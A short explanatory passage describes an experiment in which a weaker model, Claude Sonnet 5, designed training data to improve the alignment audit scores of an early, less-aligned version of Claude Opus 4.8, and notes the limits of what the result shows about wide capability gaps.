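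In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the stronger model to 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released version. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the test provides little evidence about wide capability gaps. In the 2023 experiments the weaker model supplied the supervision, but here audit scores, rather than Sonnet 5's judgment, determined which data worked.
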